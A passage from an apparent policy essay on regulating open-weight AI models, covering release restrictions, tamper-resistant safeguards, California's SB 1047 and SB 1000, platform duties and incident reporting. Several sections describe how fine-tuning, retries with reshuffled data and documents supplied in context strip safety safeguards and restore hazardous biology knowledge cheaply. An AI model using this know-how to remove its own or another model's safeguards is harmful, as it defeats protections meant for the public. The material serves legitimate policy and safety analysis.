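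The letter is mainly an argument against prohibition. A period of hosted access can serve many defenders well if they get access first, but it doesn't help those who must keep their data on their own machines, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. A short delay for the few models that advance open-weight capabilities would do these users little harm, and much less than a long delay for every model.

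### Permission to publish

The strictest requirement would let officials block a release. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would give officials this power over the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The senators had not yet published the bill's text.

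Reuters' sources described two main provisions of the bill. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, possibly including California's disclosure duties. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

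A duty of care would do little for open-weight models unless it covered foreseeable modifications. If a developer knew that people could remove a safeguard in an afternoon, it could hardly rely on that safeguard to prevent catastrophe. The power to block a release would be useful only if officials had time to test the model before the developer uploaded it, so the bill would also need a notice period. The bill's reach would depend on how it defined "most advanced". Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If the definition covered only models as capable as the best closed ones, an American open-weight model a few months behind them might escape the bill entirely.

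A power to block is less burdensome than a general licence, because developers could publish unless officials objected. But if every developer had to wait for officials to decide, the difference would be small, and either one would invite a free-speech challenge. A fixed deadline for the decision would ease both the burden and the free-speech problem. Without the power, a government that learned of an alarming test result might be unable to stop the developer from publishing the model.

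Critics also doubt that a ban would work. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He says most people would need a hosting platform or a cloud company to obtain or run a large model, and American law can reach those companies. For companies abroad, he recommends cooperating with China and making safety compliance a condition of access to the American market.

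Peng's objection is strong when the weights are already public or come from abroad, but it doesn't apply to an American developer that hasn't yet released its weights. MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would deter ordinary users even after release, but the attackers who matter most are less likely to give up, and they need to find only one copy.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

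The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to reward tested open releases instead of restricting untested ones. Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including Chinese distillation of their models. Under the proposal, to claim this protection a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

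The antitrust protection could be valuable because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Lawfare, laboratories face more legal uncertainty when they share unreleased models and private safety research than when they collaborate on released models. The public would get a steady supply of American open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute thinks many developers choose Chinese models because American companies publish theirs irregularly, making them hard to plan around. It also expects competition among hosts to keep prices close to the cost of computing.

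Unlike a licence, this bargain would bind only companies that accepted it. A laboratory that disliked the terms could give up the antitrust protection and keep its models closed. The proposal would not constrain a developer that wanted to publish an untested model and had no use for the protection, which probably describes most of the Chinese companies and many small American ones.

The schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory lost its protection whenever a model failed, it would want every model to pass. If it kept the protection, a laboratory that feared distillation might welcome a failure, because it could keep the model to itself. Congress could reduce both problems by having a government body choose the evaluators and set the pass mark in advance. A laboratory whose model failed could then publish an older or less capable one instead.

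## Can developers be required to build safeguards that survive modification?

Legislators can require developers to build safeguards into open-weight models, but this reduces misuse only if the safeguards still work once other people have the weights. Those people can easily remove trained refusals, so refusals alone would not be enough. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers embed stronger safeguards in the models themselves, but describes the methods as "early-stage and technically demanding".

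Researchers measure a safeguard's durability, or tamper resistance, by fine-tuning the protected model on the subject it is supposed to know little about and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability. They count training in tokens of text or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Most experiments use a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, such as ordinary medicine or exam questions on related biology.

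### Leaving material out of the training data

If a developer removes a subject from the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filters searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The stricter filter dropped every document with enough of those terms, about 8 per cent of the total in the main phase of training. The milder one passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

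The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this training far better than earlier safeguards, which attackers could undo within several hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also failed to restore the models' knowledge of biology, though it quickly undid another safeguard. This result is useful in itself because many people who modify a model mean no harm and could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

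The attack used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect the text to be harder to get. Their proxy questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons material would need rarer expertise.

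Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a field where the missing data is easy to find. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. These models were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost unchanged on others. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger models.

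Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Removing words and phrases made the models slightly weaker in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no measurable effect on other subjects.

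In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. At every fiftieth training step, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo the safeguard, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. General ability hardly changed, though performance in biology again fell slightly.

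Filtering training data is much better at removing knowledge than at preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with a weapon, but can be abusive or compliant without any special knowledge. None of these filtering studies tested hacking. Hacking ability probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep, so filtering out that ability might badly damage the model.

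### Supplying the missing knowledge later

An attacker may be able to give a filtered model the missing information instead of retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A user could get the same effect by attaching a folder of documents or a search tool.

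O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. That is fair when a single paper contains the answer, which is all their experiment tested. It is less reassuring when the user can't understand the papers, or needs to combine dozens of them and work out why an experiment failed. A model with good general reasoning could help with that even if its developer had filtered the subject out of its training data.

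Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also train a model against simulated attacks. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024). The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge in a finished model, then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it for 64 steps. After each simulation, the developer adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the attacked version still does badly on the dangerous subject. A second goal of the training is to preserve the model's other abilities.

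Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and attacked it in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. Before the safeguard was added, the model answered 70.5 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly. The protected model averaged 35.2 per cent after the attacks, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. However, its scores on ordinary subjects, averaged over three versions of the experiment, fell by 10.6 percentage points, and some types of fine-tuning still defeated the safeguard. TAR also did little to preserve refusals of harmful requests. After tampering, 64 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

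### Removing knowledge after training

Knowledge removal, usually called unlearning, takes less compute because it changes a finished model once. In RMU, a common method, the developer adjusts the weights so that text on the dangerous subject produces meaningless signals inside the model, while other text produces nearly the same signals as before.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested RMU on the same 8-billion-parameter model. It cut the biosecurity score from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent and lowered the score on ordinary subjects by only 1.5 points, but the attacks brought the biosecurity score back up to 64.9 per cent on average. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge, which implies that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.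 *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that after one standard method is applied, the small changes an attacker makes to the weights by retraining are enough to undo the removal.

Newer methods withstand fine-tuning better. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a second stage to several unlearning methods, which reduced how much of the removed knowledge a 3-billion-parameter model recovered under both hostile and harmless fine-tuning. The model still recovered more when the attacker used more of the relevant data.

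Developers can also train a model so that specific knowledge is easier to remove later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes training a model with 0.7 billion parameters so that a chosen set of weights absorbed what it learned about virology, then deleting those weights. The model remained worse at virology after retraining, but the retraining used only two examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a refined version of the method preserved more ordinary ability than data filtering did and also withstood hostile fine-tuning, though it made training less efficient. A single training run yields two models, so the developer could offer the complete one to vetted users as a hosted service and publish the other.

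### Why durability claims fail

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the attacks that TAR's developers had reported. Two of the three had originally failed outright and the other had partly worked. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. At least one run of every attack raised the biosecurity score above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but depended on a lucky ordering, and an attacker who fails can try again with a different one.

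They broke a second published defence in the same way, and found that more widely used training software made the attacks more reliable. They also found side effects the original tests had missed. A TAR-protected model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74 to 5 per cent, and it often produced nonsense in answer to harmless biology questions. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model had.

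In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but no longer works properly is of little use to a criminal. Every model, including five with added defences, ended with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite a review which found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred. TamperBench tested whether models still refused harmful requests, so it doesn't contradict the results on data filtering.

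Claims about filtering can also overstate the evidence. The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of *Deep Ignorance* quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* is much more cautious and says that other attacks would probably have done better than those tested.

Even measurements made in good faith are hard to compare. The table shows how much further training the filtering studies used or needed, and what the researchers counted as recovery. The last column gives that further training as a share of the original training, measured in tokens.

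| Safeguard | Parameters | Sign of recovery | Further training | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Correct answers on hazardous biology | Withstood up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | 0.25–0.4% |
| Filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
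| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | The same | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |

Filtering withstood about 3,000 times as many tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance* as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The two studies used different models, subjects and filters, and they also used different tests of when the filtering had been undone. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which is probably easier than answering specialist questions correctly, the test in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer free to choose the test could therefore make the same safeguard look strong or weak.

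### Three ways to write the duty

A law could require developers to ensure that nobody can remove the safeguard, but no method described here would let them comply. A regulator could break a safeguard to show that it had failed, but could never confirm that one would hold against every future attack. Like a duty to recall published weights, this requirement would in effect ban the release of any model that needed a safeguard.

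A duty of method would require developers to take specific steps, such as filtering a defined class of virology papers out of the training data. Developers can do this at little cost if they plan for it. The law would have to apply before training starts, because a developer who learned of the requirement afterwards would have to train the model again. An inspector could read the filtering code, search samples of the remaining data for documents the filter missed, and question the finished model on the subject.

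Outsiders can't currently check any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the results. A law could require developers to disclose those details, though the regulator should keep some of them secret. The discarded documents are a collection of dangerous material that an attacker would want for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

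The main weakness of a duty of method is that a developer can follow it and still publish a dangerous model. The filter may miss documents, or users may supply the ones it removed. A rule that named one technique would also soon be outdated. If a legislature had required document filtering in 2025, developers would have had no legal reason to adopt the stronger versions of 2026.

A measured standard would require the safeguard to withstand a specified attack. Qi and colleagues compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know from the rating how much resistance to expect, though it doesn't guarantee that the safe can never be opened.

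A comparable standard for models would have to specify the attacker's budget, the text available for fine-tuning, whether the model may consult documents, and the score that counts as failure. It should require repeated runs and a search for the best settings, and judge the safeguard by the worst result, not the average. It should also limit how much the safeguard may reduce the model's ordinary abilities. *PrivUn* (2026) criticises the usual unlearning benchmarks because they only check a model's answers and never try to restore the removed knowledge, so a regulator couldn't rely on them.

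Of the three, a measured standard is the easiest for a regulator to check, because an inspector with the weights can repeat the attack before release without relying on the developer's account of the training. Some developers already test modified versions of their models, as OpenAI described for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and the standard would fit into those tests. A model that stays harmless after a serious attack doesn't need a durable safeguard, so only other models would have to meet the standard.

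The hard part is setting the budget. Suppose the law specified $10,000 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H200 chip costs $5 an hour, so this would buy 2,000 hours, about 200 times what they estimate for one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody knows whether filtering would survive an attack of that size. If the standard also let the attacker supply documents, all the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested would fail at a much smaller budget. A strict standard could therefore amount to a ban on publishing some models, while a lenient one would stop only people with little money or skill.

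The necessary skill is also becoming easier to obtain. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an AI model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly means raising the attacker's costs. Those costs fall as computing gets cheaper, and a developer can't strengthen the copies it has already released. A regulator would need to set the attack budget that safeguards must withstand well above what a likely attacker could spend at the time of release.

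For biology, a sensible law might require developers to filter training data and measure the result. There is too little evidence to support a similar rule for hacking, and filtering out security knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

### Watermarks in image models

Some laws on AI-generated content, including California's disclosure law, call for hidden marks that let software recognise an image as artificial. A company that hosts an image model can add the mark on its own servers, but users who run the model themselves control whether the mark is added.

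The code published with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released in 2022, added an invisible watermark to each picture after the model produced it. Because the watermark wasn't part of the weights, anyone could switch it off by editing the code. In 2023, researchers at Meta and INRIA introduced a sturdier method, Stable Signature. They fine-tuned the part of the model that turns its internal calculations into a finished picture, so that every picture carried the mark without a separate step. Other researchers later removed the mark with further fine-tuning.

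Watermarks are harder to protect than data filtering in one respect, because removing a watermark takes only ordinary pictures, while restoring biology knowledge that was filtered out of the training data takes specialist text. Developers could not meet a duty to make watermarks permanent, just as they could not meet a duty to make refusals permanent.

Developers could easily comply with a duty to publish the model with marking switched on, and an inspector could check compliance by generating a few images. The model would then mark pictures made by the many users who never change the default settings, which could help a newspaper or a social network sort what it receives. The duty would do little against a forger, and the absence of a mark would not be evidence that a picture was real.

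## What can be required after release, and of whom?

Some legal duties assume that a developer still controls its model after release. The clearest example is a duty to shut the model down, which California nearly enacted in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed. The first version, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required developers, before training the largest models, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", unless they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities even after experts had modified the model.

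The definition of a full shutdown covered "all copies and derivative models" on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The duty was manageable if this meant the developer, but if it meant anyone, the developer of an open-weight model could comply only by never publishing the weights or by building in a remote switch, which anyone with the files could remove.

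Advocates of open-source models objected that only closed models could meet such a requirement. In June 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, exempted models that people obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. That describes an open licence, which anyone can accept without asking permission.

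Later that month, a committee rewrote the definition to depend on the developer's control. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The late version of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) limited the shutdown to training and to models and derivatives the developer controlled. It counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer.

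A developer could have complied with the amended duty, but this would have achieved little for an open-weight model because every downloaded copy would have kept working. California's legislators did not revive the requirement the following year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not have required them to keep that ability.

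Duties to monitor users face the same difficulty. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. A 2025 California law requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run the accounts, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not run any. Legislators responded by exempting anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it.

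That exemption depends on the licence, which is only a rough guide to control. A large company that runs central accounts for an openly licensed system might also escape the duty. The same problem would arise with a company that both publishes a model's weights and hosts the model for millions of customers.

### Revoking a licence

A developer cannot delete a downloaded model, but it may be able to withdraw the legal permission to use it. California tried to base a duty on this power in its AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which took effect on August 2, 2026. The act requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put in the output a hidden, machine-readable mark that identifies the developer, the system and the time. Text is exempt, so the act has no bearing on models that help with hacking or weapons, but it is a detailed attempt to extend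 a safety duty to the people who download a model.

The 2024 text, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment2* reproduces, required developers to oblige their licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed it, the developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

In 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 1000 to revise the act. The June draft still required license termination, but only for an "identifiable" licensee, and it shortened the deadline to 72 hours. It also said developers had no duty to monitor licensees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that these changes were meant to fit common licensing practices. TechNet, a trade association, still complained that the bill left developers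 to police other people's compliance.

GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for further changes. The coalition mainly argued that people can safely build on someone else's code because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. If developers had to revoke licences, downstream users could not be sure of keeping the software they depended on. The coalition also considered revocation unnecessary because the act already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach of a European code on AI transparency, under which developers can use a model's documentation to tell downstream users about good practice.

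The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, disputed this account of the licences. *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), written for the Conservancy, argued that none of the widely used generative AI systems was free software. That is a fair description of a chatbot on a company's servers, and most open-weight models also fall short of the strict definition of free software. But the coalition's objection depends only on the licence, and a model can have an irrevocable licence without meeting that definition.

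Kühn also argues that permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add terms, so a developer could release a model under MIT with an extra clause to satisfy California. This would work for new releases, but users would no longer get the permanent permission they expect from MIT. Copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people to share their modified versions on the same terms, already end automatically when someone breaks them. Under the GPL, anyone who cannot obey both the licence and another legal obligation also may not distribute the program at all. On Kühn's reading, a conflict with the California act could therefore stop everyone in the chain from distributing the model. That would remove the legal contradiction, but it would hurt users more than the single revocation that GitHub was worried about.

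WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that helps people document abuses on video, wanted to keep mandatory termination. It told Becker that provenance information already disappears mostly after generation, when a licensee strips the marks or an intermediary reprocesses the file. The developer's compliance protects nobody at that point, and WITNESS regarded termination as the only tool against the licensee.

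The governor signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. The enacted text, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, kept termination as an option and added another. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) summarises the change as replacing revocation with "a notice, remediation, and reporting process". The table compares the three versions.

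| Question | 2024 act | June 2026 draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do when it licenses the model? | Require the licensee to keep the marking capability | Require compliance and reserve a right to terminate | Notify the licensee of its obligations |
| Whose breach counts? | A licensee's, if the developer knows of it | An identifiable licensee's, if the developer knows of it | The same as in the June draft |
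| What must the developer do about a breach? | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What must the licensee do? | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | After a notice, repair it or stop, and report within 96 hours |

### A named licensee and an anonymous one

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image model, with its marking code switched on, under a licence that anyone can accept. A design studio in Fresno downloads the model, removes the marking code and sells access to the altered version under its own name. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a customer emails the company proof of this.

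The company now knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, so it must act by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 7. If it sends a notice at the last moment and the studio receives it immediately, the studio has until 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, to restore the marks or stop using and offering the model, and to tell the company which it did. If the studio doesn't reply, or admits that it did neither, the company must report it to the state attorney general. A week can pass after the email before the company has to report the studio, and the act sets no deadline for the report.

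The company could have terminated the studio's licence instead, but under the enacted text that is probably weaker. The 2024 act required a licensee to stop once it had lost its licence, whereas SB 1000 requires a licensee to stop only if it has received a notice. A company that terminates also has no duty to tell the attorney general. It would have to enforce the termination itself, through contract or copyright law, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

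The notice also largely resolves GitHub's objection. It works even if the licence is irrevocable, because the state orders the studio to stop and the developer only has to pass on what it knows.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and for developers each day counts as a separate violation. SB 1000 removed the original threshold of a million monthly users, so the act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. The act probably covers the Fresno studio, which would then owe $35,000 for a week of selling unmarked images. But the legislature dropped a clause that expressly let the state ask a court for an injunction against a licensee, though the attorney general may have other grounds for seeking one.

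Suppose someone called pixelwren posts an altered copy of the same model on a file-sharing forum. The company sees the post but cannot find out who wrote it. There is no identifiable licensee, so the company does not have to send a notice or report anything, and it has no duty to investigate. The act doesn't define "identifiable", and a lawyer could argue that an account which accepts messages is identifiable enough to receive a notice. If pixelwren ignored that notice, the company's report to the attorney general would identify pixelwren only by screen name. Pixelwren has the same legal duties as the studio because the altered model is publicly accessible, but the state would have to identify pixelwren before it could collect a penalty.

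These requirements have even less effect on two other people. Someone who removes the marking code at home and posts only the pictures has not made a system publicly accessible, so the developer's duties don't apply to them, and nobody will send them a notice unless the company learns their name. Someone who downloads pixelwren's version has not modified anything, and the procedure applies only to a licensee who made the modification, so it would not begin even if the company knew who they were.

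### Hosting platforms

Under AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), from January 1, 2027, a hosting platform also may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the required marks. A hosting platform is any website or app that offers a generative system's source code or weights to California residents, whether free or paid. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

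Unlike the developer's duty, this duty reaches pixelwren's model, because a platform can take down a file without knowing who uploaded it. If the company that made the original model emailed the platform about the altered copy, the platform would then know enough to make further hosting unlawful. No law requires the company to send that email, although it would take a few minutes and would probably reduce harm more than a notice to an anonymous account.

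Because of the word "knowingly", platforms don't have to inspect every upload, but they still face awkward decisions about complaints. SB 1000 removed the user threshold for developers, which greatly increased the number of models that a platform might unlawfully host. A platform that kept 200 obscure image models after receiving complaints about them could face $1 million in penalties if a court counted each model as one violation. Testing each model takes staff time, whereas deleting it costs the platform almost nothing. Cautious platforms will probably delete too much, or require uploaders to declare that their models comply.

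The rule's wording makes this worse. In some image models, separate code adds the mark, as it did in Stable Diffusion, and the weights alone don't add one. It is unclear whether a platform that hosts only the weights of such a model is hosting a system that "does not place disclosures". Read literally, the rule would also cover language models, which don't place marks because the act doesn't require them on text. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, but a platform's lawyers may not want to rely on a court doing so.

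A platform duty for models that are dangerous in other ways would need a clearer test. Anyone can check for a watermark by generating a few pictures, but a platform can't easily tell whether an uploaded model would help someone make a weapon. It could more easily act on a list, for example by removing copies of a model that a regulator had named. It could find exact copies by comparing files automatically, but altered copies would need closer examination. Determined users would still find copies on foreign sites or share them directly.

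### When a modifier takes on the duties

Under the European rule, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it must document what it changed but not how the first developer built the model.

The test is easy to apply and exempts hobbyists, but it has little to do with danger. The fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering experiments used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Computation is proportional to tokens for a given model, so the attack would have needed about 600 times as much computation to reach the European threshold.

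California's legislators considered similar rules for SB 1047. According to MultiState, the June 2024 amendments would have released the original developer from responsibility for a modified model if someone else had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original computation. Under the later text that AGORA reproduces, someone who modified a model would have become a developer if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Both versions would have treated almost everyone who strips out safeguards as an ordinary user.

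SB 1000 instead depends on what a modification does. The Fresno studio would have broken the rule even if it had only deleted three lines of code, with no computation at all. Legislators could write a similar rule for language models, requiring anyone who deliberately removes a specified safeguard and publishes the result to test, label or withdraw the altered model. The rule would bind companies and researchers who publish under their own names. Security teams remove refusals to study attacks, so the rule would need an exception for them. Anonymous uploaders would mostly ignore it, and enforcement against their files would again depend on the platforms.

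### Stewards and deployers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, shows how a legislature can put lighter duties on those who maintain a product without selling it. Slater notes that the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and creates a separate regime for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software used in companies' products. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, so far as it is involved in developing the software, report vulnerabilities it knows attackers are exploiting. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine it.

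A similar regime could suit a university or charity that maintains an open-weight model. The organisation could keep a contact address for safety reports, publish known problems and tell a regulator about serious misuse. The regime would suit Moonshot or Z.ai less well, because those companies earn money from hosted versions of the models they publish. They are closer to the commercial manufacturers that bear the full duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The lack of fines is also a weakness, since a steward that ignored an order would risk little beyond its reputation.

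Deployers can do much more, whether they built the model or downloaded it, because they can monitor their users. Slater cites an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model alone, because many harms depend on how and where someone uses it. A model that drafts polite emails can help an office worker or a fraudster, and only someone who can observe its use has much chance of telling which.

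The EU's AI Act follows this reasoning for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the postponed rules apply, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These duties work equally well for open-weight and closed models. They do not cover most services that only sell access to a general-purpose model, even though these account for a large share of open-weight use. A law could require those services to watch for large-scale hacking or to check the identity of their heaviest users.

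Obligations could also fall on companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off those customers' access. But it would have covered only customers who used enough computing power to train one of the largest models. Someone who spends $1,000 on an attack with a downloaded model would have been far below that threshold, and lowering it would require cloud companies to scrutinise many harmless customers.

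### Reporting incidents

A developer that has published its weights can still report what it learns about their misuse, and several laws require it to. Under each law, the deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer never has to report something it could not have known.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's attorney general | 72 hours |
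| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, if they cause death or injury. When a developer has released the weights publicly under a licence that permits changes, neither is likely to be unauthorised. Misuse by a third party is therefore reportable mainly when it causes harm that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

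Suppose criminals use an altered open-weight model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies because staff can't see her records. On March 1 a security firm tells the developer which model the criminals used. If the model is large enough to pose systemic risk under the AI Act and its developer has signed the Code of Practice, the developer must send the AI Office a first report by March 11, because the Code allows ten days to report a death. Under SB 53 the developer would probably not have to report anything, because one death is far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the criminals directed the attack themselves.

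SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents affecting their model or "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". A downloaded copy counted as a derivative that the developer did not control, so a developer could have argued that it did not have to report the hospital attack.

These duties also depend on how developers learn about incidents. The developer of a hosted model may notice an attack in its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model will usually hear about it from a victim, the police, a researcher or the news. A company that would prefer not to report can avoid finding out. The Code of Practice partly prevents this by expecting companies to search public sources, such as news coverage and research, and to make it easy for users and modifiers to contact them. SB 1047 would have started the 72-hour reporting period once a developer knew enough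 to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so a company could not have waited for certainty. Legislators could combine the two approaches without requiring any company to trace copies.

An incident report can let officials warn other hospitals, though it can't stop the criminals from using their copy of the model. It also gives regulators evidence of how people use published models, which they need when they judge the next release. Officials who received the notification emails for encryption code learned only that the code existed. An incident report contains information they may have no other way to get, so there is a better case that it reduces harm.

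### Warnings, fixes and withdrawal

Developers can also warn users about a problem and publish a corrected model. How much this helps depends on whom the problem hurts. If a model writes insecure code or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the problem hurts its users, so they have good reason to install a fix, as with ordinary software. A duty to warn them promptly and to offer a corrected version for a reasonable period would resemble existing duties for other products, and an inspector could easily check compliance.

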